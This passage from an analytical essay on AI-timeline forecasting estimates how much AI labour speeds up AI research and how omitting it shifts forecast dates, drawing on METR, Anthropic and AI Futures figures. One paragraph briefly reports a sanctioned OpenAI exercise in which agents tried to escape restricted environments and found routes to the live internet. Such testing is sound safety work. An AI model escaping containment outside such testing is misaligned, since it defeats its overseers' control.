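Running the system also takes computing power away from experiments. If a laboratory devotes 20% of its computing power to running copies of its model and the rest to experiments, and if experiments are the only bottleneck, the copies must make each unit of experimental computing 25% more productive for progress to be as fast as it would be without them. They may fail to do this when they generate more ideas than anyone can test. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that proposing an experiment now takes little effort while training remains slow, and that many proposed ideas bring no improvement, so a large share of time and computing goes into runs that researchers later discard. But a laboratory can track how much computing the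 copies use, and it would presumably cut back if they slowed progress more than they sped it up. This loss should therefore be limited to misjudgements and to periods when managers are still learning what the copies are good for.

Safety work is harder to classify. Copies that test safeguards add little directly to the capabilities that a timeline question is about, and they save almost no time. They may also find a problem that justifies a pause. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to escape from its restricted environments, and Asianet Newsable quotes the company's statement that they found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet. These findings lengthened the list of repairs, but OpenAI also learned from them what to repair, and training resumed afterward. Without the agents, people would have had to do the same search, probably more slowly, or the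 company would have restarted training with the flaws in place. It's unclear which of these would have brought the next milestone sooner.

The argument that leaving a system out could make the forecast too fast is strongest for a system built mainly for safety. LawZero wants Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail that blocks risky actions, and a working guardrail will stop some experiments that other AI agents would have run. If Scientist AI blocked many experiments and did little research, a forecast that left it out could predict AI milestones too early.

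### The record of human forecasters

If forecasts of AI progress have generally been too slow, that might seem to support the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The institute asked a panel to predict the best accuracy any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It had earlier found the same tendency in experts and superforecasters on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

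A reader's comment under the article makes the miss look smaller. The test had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers, and the median forecast of 14% means about two. At the time of the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. By this count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI systems could already solve collectively. The median forecast was still clearly too low, because the panel was asked to forecast an individual model's score. But a gap of three problems is weak evidence for a four-year error, and the results on the three older benchmarks are stronger evidence.

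Even a large and well-established underestimate would not show that leaving out AI labour caused it. Nobody told these forecasters to assume that AI systems would do no research. They may have left AI labour out because they extended an old trend, thought the tools were overrated, or never considered the matter. Forecasts can also be too slow because forecasters misjudge investment, new training methods or the difficulty of a benchmark. The dates suggest that these other causes explain most of the underestimate here. If the median OpenAI researcher still used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, AI labour can't have contributed much to GPT-5.2, and it contributed even less to the models that beat the forecasts on MATH and MMLU.

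The METR pilot study of 2025 comes closer, because the same people forecast the future with and without an assumption about AI's research ability. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

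The superforecasters' median forecast for this threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Assuming instead that AI beats people at the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench test hardly changed anyone's forecast, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

The superforecasters' numbers roughly imply a forecast for a world without such systems. Suppose someone holds both medians and gives a 30% chance (an invented figure) that AI will reach the month-long level. To be consistent, they must give the acceleration about a 4% chance if AI does not reach it, because 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 3.7% is 8%. Leaving out the AI systems' research work would then cut the estimate from 18% to 4%. The same calculation for the experts gives 19.8%, almost no change from 20.5%. The two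 groups had the same information but disagree about whether that work matters.

This study doesn't measure the omission error either. It asked participants to suppose a test result, and a good result is also evidence that AI is advancing quickly for other reasons. The answers therefore combine the effect of AI labour with what the existence of that labour reveals about AI progress. The study also asked about all AI systems together and the chance of an acceleration, while the omission error concerns one system and a date. There were 18 participants, some of whom apparently understood the questions differently, so METR treats the numbers as only suggestive.

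Human forecasts vary enough to hide an error of a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### The record of AI forecasters

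AI systems now forecast fairly well on general questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) covers 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did clearly worse than a group of experts. They may not do as well on questions about AI progress, since *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) presents evidence that AI forecasters' skill varies with the kind of question.

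The shortest-range evidence about AI research comes from Bansal and colleagues, who tested 288 ideas for improving or worsening a machine learning program and asked five current models to predict the change in score. The best model's predictions, from Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49), and GPT-6 Astra's accounted for 38%. All five models underestimated the large changes. When the real change was two units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, and the weakest model predicted about 0.5.

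The figures do not show that AI systems are too cautious about AI research. A forecaster who can see only some of the causes of an outcome should make predictions that are less extreme than the outcomes. The test for caution is how much the real result changes, on average, for each unit of predicted change. This is R² divided by the slope of the fitted line. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so the model's predictions were slightly too bold. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models. Half of the ideas were meant to make the program worse, and the models underestimated large losses as well as large gains. They also rated their own ideas no higher or lower than those of other models.

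The main evidence on date forecasts comes from a test called CUSP, described by Wu, Lu and colleagues in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). They built it from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Six models had to predict the month in which an advance would become public. On advances that appeared after their training data ended, all six were too late. The median error was 4 months for LLaMA 3.3, 6.5 for GPT-5.4, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 for GPT-4o.

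Much of this lateness may come from how the test works. Every advance in it had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so all the correct answers for it fell within about seven months, and any later date was bound to be wrong. In one question, GPT-5.4 expected a particular finding about opioid receptors in November 2029, almost four years after it actually appeared in December 2025. But hundreds of equally plausible findings did not appear by then and are missing from the test. A forecaster with sensible expectations would look late on a list made up only of advances that had already happened. A trivial rule that always named the average date scored 0.857 on these questions, against 0.270 for GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models default to certain dates, but the rule also had the advantage of always picking a date inside the window.

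One of their questions avoids the problem because they set it before anyone knew the answer. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of whether AI agents can operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to forecast when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is the right kind of question for measuring how AI systems forecast AI, but they asked only one like it.

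People seem to do better on this material, at least compared with an old model. Given the same evidence on 100 AI advances, human participants scored 0.65 for dates and GPT-4o scored 0.54. The participants took part after many of the advances had happened, so memory may have helped them, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised.

CUSP provides weak evidence that missing AI labour is not the main cause of late dates. The models dated AI advances best, with an average score of 0.481, compared with 0.286 in medicine, 0.272 in biology and 0.198 in chemistry. If models were late because they ignored the research that AI systems do, their dates should be worst in AI, where those systems do most of their research. AI papers and leaderboards may simply be easier to date than laboratory discoveries, so the comparison can't exclude a smaller effect. None of these studies had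 a model forecast the same date twice, once counting its own work and once leaving it out.

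## How much AI systems now speed up AI research

The size of the omission error depends first on how much AI systems speed up AI research. This speedup, called uplift, is the speed of AI research with AI help divided by its speed without it. An uplift of 1.3 means that AI help makes research 30% faster.

Uplift is hard to measure because no laboratory can be compared with an identical one that works without AI. Companies instead publish the share of their code that AI writes, the share of research tasks that AI leads, and the output of each employee. These numbers rose greatly in 2026, but they don't measure uplift. At Anthropic, AI writes over 80% of the code and some staff say they are 12 times as productive, yet the best outside evidence implies an uplift of about 1.6.

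### Code written by AI

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure covers only lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

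The count is probably about right, but lines of code are a poor measure of time saved. If a researcher used to spend a third of the week writing code and now leaves 80% of it to Claude, that frees at most 27% of the week, and some of that time goes to checking Claude's code.

In April 2026, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says it would not have been done without Claude, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work.

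### Tasks led by AI

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, and none was at AL5.

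IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Because Claude was rating work done with Claude, the ratings may be biased. Any bias would have little effect on the measured rise since February if it stayed constant, but nobody outside Anthropic has checked whether it did.

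The index also does not measure speed. If Claude leads a task and finishes it no sooner than a person would have, the index rises but research does not speed up.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that still works under human direction but does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

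Claude agents designed all their own experiments in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The company gave them the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

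### Output per person

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic considers this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their output at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, on average. That was double what staff had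 reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The newer figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack.

There is good reason to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

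Work records are better evidence. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Productive people adopting AI earlier can't explain this rise, but it could still be explained by people starting to use a tool when they get a project that suits it.

Even a perfect measure of output per person would not show how much AI speeds up research overall, because a researcher who uses AI to prepare experiments four times as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run them on.

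### Why large gains on tasks give small gains overall

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster. AI progress did not become 52 times faster, and Anthropic warns against reading the number as a real-world training speed-up.

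A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, explains how a large gain in one part of a process shrinks in the total. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI then makes a share s of that time k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half the work on a project five times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.67. If AI did that half instantly, the speed-up would be only 2, because the other half would take as long as before.

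| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |

Since s is a share of time, neither the 80% of code nor the 26% of tasks can be used as its value. Both could be large even if most of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, deciding what to try next and checking results.

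The staff's 12-fold gains could also be consistent with a much smaller overall speedup. Under the formula, if people really did their own work 12 times as fast and research as a whole went twice as fast, that work would have made up about 55% of the original time. The rest would be waiting and other steps that AI had not shortened.

Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as its staff produce more code. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026,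 so some of the time saved on research goes into running the agents.

The same gap could appear at any software company. Suppose AI lets programmers write code three times as fast, but the company releases new versions only 1.3 times as often. The formula gives that result if coding was about a third of the work behind a release. Each release might also contain more than before, in which case counting releases would miss part of the gain.

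Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher who can test ten variants with the effort of one may find a better method, and the formula would not count that gain. But a single step that isn't sped up can limit overall progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that a laboratory could automate nearly all its research without any acceleration, because people still have to set the direction. Automating that last step might speed up progress dramatically, although the share of automated work would hardly change. In the table's terms, if AI makes work 50 times faster, extending it from 90% to 100% of working time raises the overall speed-up from 8.5 to 50 times.

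### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside measurement of overall speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

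METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including some it has not released, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

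The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Understated scores would make the acceleration at Anthropic look larger than it was. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

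Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the index may exaggerate how much the models have improved, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the redactions were necessary to avoid giving competitors "a road map for others to go faster". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that it's hard to say exactly how much.

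Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up AI progress were already close to a factor of two. A doubling matters to the company because its safety policy sets a threshold at compressing two years of AI progress (at the 2018–2024 pace) into one. Its public report in August described the speed-up as substantial but less than a doubling. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling due to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 there, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

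### From acceleration to uplift

METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace in the past year with its pace in earlier years. It isn't an uplift either, because uplift compares the present pace with what it would be now without AI. A short calculation from METR's published figures gives an uplift, but the result is an inference.

Set the earlier pace at 1, so that the present pace is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase of 0.9, other causes account for the remaining 0.18. Without the additional AI help, the pace would be 1.18, and the uplift is 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6. The result changes with the size of the acceleration and with AI's share of it:

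| Present pace (earlier pace = 1) | AI caused half the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

AI already helped with research in the earlier years, but these figures assume it did not. If that help made research 10% faster, every figure in the table rises by 10%, and the middle one becomes about 1.8. The calculation also assumes that a point on the index takes as much research progress to gain now as it did in 2024. If points have become harder to gain, research has sped up by more than the scores indicate.

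The outside evidence covers only one company, Anthropic. Its staff use internal models that nobody else has, so the speedup could be smaller at laboratories with weaker models or less computing power to run them.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

An uplift of 1.6 could be a one-time increase, after which progress continues steadily at the faster pace. Or the uplift could keep growing, as better models speed up the research that produces still better models. The outcome depends on whether AI's help grows faster than research gets harder.

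Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did. If the next improvement of the same size takes 10% more work, the time between improvements shrinks by about 8% at each step (1.1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.92), and progress keeps accelerating. If it takes 30% more work, the time grows by about 8% at each step, and progress slows down even though AI helps more every year.

Economists and forecasters disagree about which case applies. In their survey of the theoretical work, Chan and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson, who explore how software improvements alone could make progress accelerate, and Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone probably won't do so. Much of the dispute concerns computing power. Whitfill and Wu argue that frontier experiments need both research labour and computing power, so increasing only one helps little. Ho and Whitfill find problems with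 both the data and the models used to study the question.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The Indian Express reports that Claude still contributes mainly as an assistant to human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

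A year of data can hardly distinguish a one-time jump from accelerating progress. Thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at publicly released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but they also come from a short period, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. Scores from the next few models would show much more clearly whether the pace is still rising.

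Anthropic argues that its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems. In that case, Amdahl's law would allow the acceleration to compound only for a while. If people must always do 5% of the original work at the old speed, the overall speed-up can approach a factor of 20 but never exceed it. That is far above 1.6, so this limit may not matter for many years, and computing power could become the constraint long before then.

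The limit would disappear if Claude learned to make those choices too. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model then compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But when Anthropic chose 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time, so Claude seems better at catching mistakes than at replacing good judgement.

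### What outsiders would need to measure

Chan and colleagues, several of whom work at the research centre GovAI, propose 14 ways to measure automated AI research. Three of them would provide the data needed to estimate uplift. Software that records how researchers spend their time would show how much of the work AI could shorten. Experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and people working with AI would show how much AI speeds up each kind of task. Companies could track how much less computing power they need each year to reach a fixed level of performance, which would show whether progress itself is speeding up.

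Each way of measuring how much AI speeds up AI research has weaknesses. Time records miss the hours a researcher spends thinking away from the screen. Experiments must use tasks small enough to repeat, while real research is longer and less clearly defined. Falling computing needs show that progress is faster but not why, since better data or larger training runs can have the same effect. Companies would collect most of the numbers and could have reasons to skew them, so Chan and colleagues recommend that independent organisations check them.

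No independent series of uplift estimates seems to exist. Anthropic plans to update its own index regularly, but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic in autumn 2026. It supports an uplift of about 1.6, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.1 if METR is right that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI's share is much smaller or larger, the uplift could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 3.

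## How far a missing contribution moves the forecast date

The same 30% speed-up can move the forecast date by a few weeks or several years, depending on whether AI's help keeps growing and how much of that help the forecast leaves out.

The numbers in this example are mostly invented. Suppose that people working without AI would need another D = 6 years to reach some milestone. AI now adds a = 0.3 to the speed of their research, an uplift of 1.3, which is near the cautious end of the range that METR's assessment supports. A predictor leaves out a fraction f of that addition, where f is 0.1 if the predictor omits one system that supplies a tenth of AI's help, and 1 if it omits all AI labour. T is the number of years until the milestone when all the help is counted, and the omission error is how many years later the predictor's date falls.

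### Step 1: the help stays constant

If AI goes on adding 30% and no more, the time to the milestone is a simple division:

T = D / (1 + a) = 6 / 1.3 ≈ 4.6 years

A predictor that leaves out a fraction f of the help gets D / (1 + (1 − f)a) instead. Leaving out a tenth makes the forecast 1.3 months late, and leaving out half makes it 7 months late. Leaving out everything gives the full 6 years, about 17 months late. The error is roughly proportional to the share omitted.

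### Step 2: the help doubles every five months

Constant help is hard to believe after 2026. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, published an estimate in August of how fast one part of it is growing. It looked at coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put this at 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. Coding is only part of research, so AI's help with research as a whole may well double more slowly. Borrowing his figure anyway, with d = 5/12 of a year, research speed after t years is 1 + a·2^(t/d). Adding up the progress until the milestone gives

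T + (a·d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1) = D

The first term is the progress people would have made alone, and the second is what AI adds. T has no neat formula, but trial and error gives about 1.90 years. By then research runs at about 8 times its unaided speed.

Leaving out a tenth of the system's research help now moves the forecast date later by only about 3 weeks, and leaving out half moves it by about 4 months. Leaving out all of it returns the forecast to 6 years, which is about 4 years too long.

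The partial errors are small because help that doubles quickly also catches up quickly. If the predictor leaves out half, its imagined AI systems give as much help in five months' time as the real ones give today. From then on, imagined research runs through the same speeds as real research, five months behind. It has also made some progress during those five months, so it finishes less than five months late. In general, the delay is at most

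d × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Leaving out a tenth of the system's help delays the forecast date by at most 0.8 months. Leaving out half delays it by at most 5 months, and leaving out nine tenths by at most about 17 months, compared with an actual delay of 14. Each time the remaining help halves, the forecast slips by at most another five months. The limit is infinite only when f, the fraction left out, is 1, because help that starts at zero stays at zero however often it doubles.

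This result depends very little on the value of a. With a = 0.6, the central figure from METR's evidence, the milestone is 1.6 years away instead of 1.9, but leaving out half of the help still moves the forecast date about 4 months later. The doubling time matters more. If the help doubles every ten months, leaving out half moves the date nearly 7 months later, and leaving out all of it moves the date 3.2 years later.

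Assuming that the help won't grow can cause a much larger error than overlooking half of it. A predictor that counts all of today's help but assumes it will stay at 30% forecasts 4.6 years when the answer is 1.9, which is 2.7 years too late. If it left out nine tenths of the help but got the growth right, its error would be less than half as large.

### Step 3: the help grows with progress itself

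In Step 2, AI systems' help with research doubled on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast research progressed. But AI systems become more helpful because research improves them, so a predictor that leaves out some of this help should also expect the rest to grow more slowly.

Let x be the progress made so far, measured in years of unaided research, and let the help double each time x rises by one. Research speed is then 1 + a·e^(kx), with k = ln 2. A small stretch of progress dx takes dx / (1 + a·e^(kx)) years, and adding these up from 0 to D gives

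T = D − (1/k) × ln((1 + a·e^(kD)) / (1 + a))

Six doublings turn 0.3 into 19.2, so T is 6 − log₂(20.2 / 1.3), or about 2.04 years. That's close to the answer in Step 2, but partial omissions move the forecast date about twice as far as they did there. Leaving out a tenth of the help moves it by 1.3 months, and leaving out half moves it by 9 months.

The 9 months are a delay at the start of the forecast minus a small saving at the end. A predictor that leaves out half of AI's help starts one doubling behind, so its forecast needs a full year's worth of unaided progress before AI's help reaches its real present level. With only half the help, that takes almost 10 months. The forecast then follows the real path but can stop that much progress sooner, which saves less than a month because research is so fast by the end.

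| Share of AI's help left out | Delay if help stays constant | Delay if help doubles every 5 months | Delay if help grows with progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 months | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| 100% | 17 months | 49 months | 47 months |

If AI help stays constant, leaving out all AI labour moves the forecast date about 13 times as far as leaving out a tenth of it. If the help grows, the ratio is 36 to 77. The instruction "assume that you do not exist" therefore causes an error of weeks or months, while "assume that no AI does research" causes an error of years, even though both look like versions of the same precaution.

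The table assumes that the missing share stays constant. The share one system accounts for depends on what other systems would do in its place. If removing the system also removes its successors, the share grows over time and the error moves towards the bottom row.

### Why these delays may be too large

In the illustration, AI speeds up every part of a year's unaided progress. But some of that progress comes from new chips and new staff, and AI research labour doesn't make those arrive sooner.

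AI research also has diminishing returns, so companies have to keep increasing their inputs to hold a steady pace. Suppose the total input of people and experiments doubles every year. The six years of unaided research then contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 units of research, about half of them in the final year. Constant help from AI still makes each unit 30% more productive, but the laboratory can't do the final year's work before it has the final year's resources. It reaches the milestone after about 5.6 years, so a forecast that leaves out the help is 4.5 months too late, compared with 17 months if inputs were constant. If the help doubles every five months, leaving out all of it makes the forecast about 3.3 years too late, compared with 4.1 years under constant inputs.

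A shortage of computing power has a similar effect. If laboratories can't run enough experiments to go faster than 3 times the unaided speed, the milestone in Step 2 is 2.4 years away, and leaving out all AI labour moves the forecast 3.6 years later. Leaving out half moves it only 3 months later if the remaining systems eventually reach the same ceiling. If the predictor still leaves out half of the help at the ceiling, the forecast moves 11 months later, well over the five-month limit, which holds only while the help keeps doubling. The ceiling can therefore increase the error from leaving out part of the help, although it always reduces the error from leaving out all of it.

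Diminishing returns can also increase the effect of leaving out half the help. If each doubling of the help in Step 3 takes 30% more research than the previous one, leaving out half moves the forecast date by 11 months instead of 9, because help that grows more slowly takes longer to make up the missing half. Leaving out all of it moves the date by 3.5 years instead of 4.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI had fully automated AI research, software would progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Step 2 ends at 8 times the unaided pace, which is about the speed Forethought expects from complete automation, and Step 3 ends well above that, at 20 times. If the milestone falls short of complete automation, both speeds are probably too high.

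### METR's model

Published timeline models include growing inputs and diminishing returns, so they offer a better idea of how much AI labour matters. The simplest recent one is in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026 after about 15 hours of work. It has 8 parameters, which Kwa calls "basically educated guesses". Its central equation, with m for the share of research tasks that AI has automated, is

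rate of change of S = (L / (1 − m))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

AI labour enters the equation only through 1 − m, the share of tasks AI can't yet do. People work on those tasks, so when AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The equation omits the AI systems' own effort because the model assumes they work fast enough never to cause delays. As S and C grow, m rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

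Kwa's ranges put the exponent α at roughly 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in labour per task makes research only about 2.6 times as fast (100^0.21 ≈ 2.6). This is the speedup when AI does 99% of AI research, compared with the same people using the same chips without AI. The model assumes that AI had automated a quarter to a half of the tasks as of January 2026, which by the same arithmetic made research only 6% to 16% faster.

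The median forecast for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa varied each parameter and found that the results depend most on β and on how quickly better AI leads to more automation. The weight given to labour makes surprisingly little difference. He explains that labour and computing power are both growing fast, so progress continues whichever gets more weight.

Kwa does not report a run without AI labour, but putting mid-range values into his equations (α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69, β = 0.65 and 37.5% automation at the start) gives a rough reconstruction of his forecast. It reaches 99% automation early in 2033, a little later than his own median. Setting the AI labour term to 1 throughout, with everything else unchanged, moves the date to the end of 2033, so the omission error for all AI labour is about ten months. With labour at the top of its range (α = 0.35, ζ = 0.65), the error is about 17 months.

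That is far below the 4 years in the illustration, mainly because the model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold and human labour doubles every year until 2029. With that much growth, people would reach the milestone fairly soon anyway. An operator who also removed the chips bought with revenue from AI products would get a much later date.

Kwa says several of his assumptions are deliberately conservative, including the one that AI never automates everything. He would have liked to test the model on earlier data, but thinks this is probably not feasible because AI did so little of the research before 2025, so there is not yet a long record for checking the AI labour term.

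### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

AI contributes to research in this model in two ways. Coding agents take over a growing share of programming, which makes experiments faster to prepare. AI systems also get better at what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from the results. Faster coding helps less and less once the computing power needed for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so most of the model's very fast scenarios depend on it. The taste effect becomes important mainly after the Automated Coder arrives.

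Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was 2030 at the end of December 2025, and by spring 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028. The August update changed the group's forecasts only slightly. They now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down.

The best published evidence on how much AI labour matters comes from the group's correction of its own earlier work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the new model with one of the two in AI 2027. Using median parameters, the old model put a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone) in January 2027, and the new one puts it in December 2031. The forecasters break the five years down as follows:

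| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI labour speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 years later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year later |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
| Other parameter estimates | about 1 year later |

The 2-year shift comes from reducing AI's contribution rather than removing it. One reason for the reduction was diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, progress gets harder as it advances, so a constant doubling loses some of its effect.

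The other reason was that the old model credited AI with too much help in the years before the milestone, partly because of a programming error. AI 2027 gives an example in which the uplift is 1.1 today and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the uplift should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. This error alone shifted the median of AI 2027's other model by about 9 months, although the uplift was right at both ends. A timeline forecast evidently depends a good deal on how much AI helps in the middle years, about which today's measurements provide little information.

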